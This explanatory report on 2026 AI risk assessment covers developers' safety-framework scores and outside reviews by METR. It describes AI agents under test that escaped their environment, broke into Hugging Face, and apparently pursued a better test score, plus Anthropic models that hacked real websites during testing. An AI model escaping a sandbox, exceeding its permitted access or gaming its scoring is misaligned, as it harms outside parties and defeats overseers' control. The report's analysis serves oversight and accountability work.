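| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (mitigations) | 21% | 54% |
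| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could make the largest quick gains in governance by copying one another's practices. Few had described an executive responsible for risk, for example, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Analysis is harder to improve, because a company that combined the best existing practices would still score only 39%.

Most of the companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had identified before, because they focused on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Plans for dealing with a loss of control over AI were also weak, and often described research a company hoped to do instead of measures it would take.

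These percentages measure companies' written commitments, not how dangerous the companies are. A company could do better or worse in practice, and a commitment could earn points without being a good one. The scoring also required judgement, and the team took its standard from a proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the scorers. Another team might reasonably have weighted the criteria differently, but the frameworks typically say that a company "may consider" pausing development, which is not a firm promise under any plausible weighting.

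Anthropic's case also shows that a relatively high score does not guarantee sound safeguards. Its framework scored highest of the 12, but its biological safeguards had already had a gap for seven months when the scores came out.

### Had anyone anticipated the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research later published detailed reports on the incident, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The incident surprised OpenAI's officials, and in August the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily reports.

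METR's Frontier Risk Report came closest to anticipating the July break-in. Two months earlier, METR had warned that agents at four companies, including OpenAI, plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to act without permission on a small scale, and that the danger was growing.

But METR mainly asked whether agents could set themselves up secretly and resist removal. Its summary doesn't describe agents in a test breaking into another company. A security manager at OpenAI could have fully accepted METR's conclusion without expecting the trouble to start in the test environment.

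Developers' frameworks also covered the relevant hazards, but separately. Cyberattacks were a standard category, usually with tests of what a model could do, and several frameworks discussed loss of control. The break-in involved both, so assessors who examined each one separately could have missed it, just as they could miss the combined risk from the model's errors and caseworkers' over-reliance.

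Anthropic's eight pathways are a better match in some ways, because they include agents that escape or interfere with other AI developers. Mowshowitz objects that the pathways concern deliberate harm, whereas most of the harm in the OpenAI incident was a side effect of the agents pursuing another goal. METR's findings support this, since the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. An assessor who looked only for hostile plans could have missed that the agents were trying to get a better score.

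The incident also led Anthropic to go back over 141,006 runs from its own tests. It found three incidents in which, Mowshowitz reports, its models had hacked real websites. Nobody at the company had noticed at the time. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that these were the only ones.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so a check of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. An assessor would have needed either to search all the runs or to ask in advance what would happen if a test environment turned out to be connected to the real internet. Asking that question takes almost no effort, and someone looking systematically at how the company runs its tests could have done so.

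The published assessments therefore identified the hazard better than they described the scenario. Before July, a developer could have read that its agents might act without permission, but not learned which access to block. In written testimony to the US Senate in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed how to anticipate such incidents, according to METR.

### Should developers assess themselves?

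Developers have the best access. They can examine a model during training, interview anyone on their staff and search their own records. Outsiders see what the developer lets them see, and METR's arrangements in 2026 varied a great deal:

| METR's work | What METR could use | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and private information from four companies | They could leave silently and redact their own private information, but not veto the report |
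| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could review and edit the text |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| R&D review and companion study, November | A private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact private information, and removed most of the key evidence from the study |

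Better access affected the results. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR believed the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

The November study had more of all three, although METR didn't get to try Anthropic's unreleased models. Data about those models made the speed-up much clearer than public releases had. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so the private evidence changed the minds of experts who already followed the subject closely.

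Developers also know more about their own systems, but they can be too close to the work to see mistakes in it. METR, an outside reviewer, had to point out that Anthropic had counted a blank survey answer as a "no". METR's staff know the field well enough to notice such mistakes, and they had no product to launch. An auditor without that knowledge might only have checked that the survey existed.

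Independence is hard to arrange, even when the assessor is unpaid. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR also worked unpaid on the September summary, but Anthropic could edit that text before METR signed off on it. A company can also influence an assessor by deciding what the assessor may see and publish, and whether to invite it back. One reader of METR's Frontier Risk Report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

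A legal right of access would change that, because an assessor could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its next assessment. Until then, contracts can provide some of the same protection. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future reviews to have different terms from theirs, after Anthropic announced a new approach to independent evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

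METR's November work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, outsiders studying three threat models at four companies twice a year would need about 660 person-weeks a year, or roughly 14 full-time people. Companies that spend billions of dollars on AI could easily pay for that through a common fund that none of them controlled. It might be harder to find 14 people who have the right skills and don't want to work for one of the companies.

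It would also help if outside assessors didn't all work for the same organisation. METR has done much of the outside work, and says on its website that it has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Any blind spot in its methods could affect what the public knows about all five companies. A second team could repeat one of METR's studies from the same private data, without first seeing METR's conclusions.
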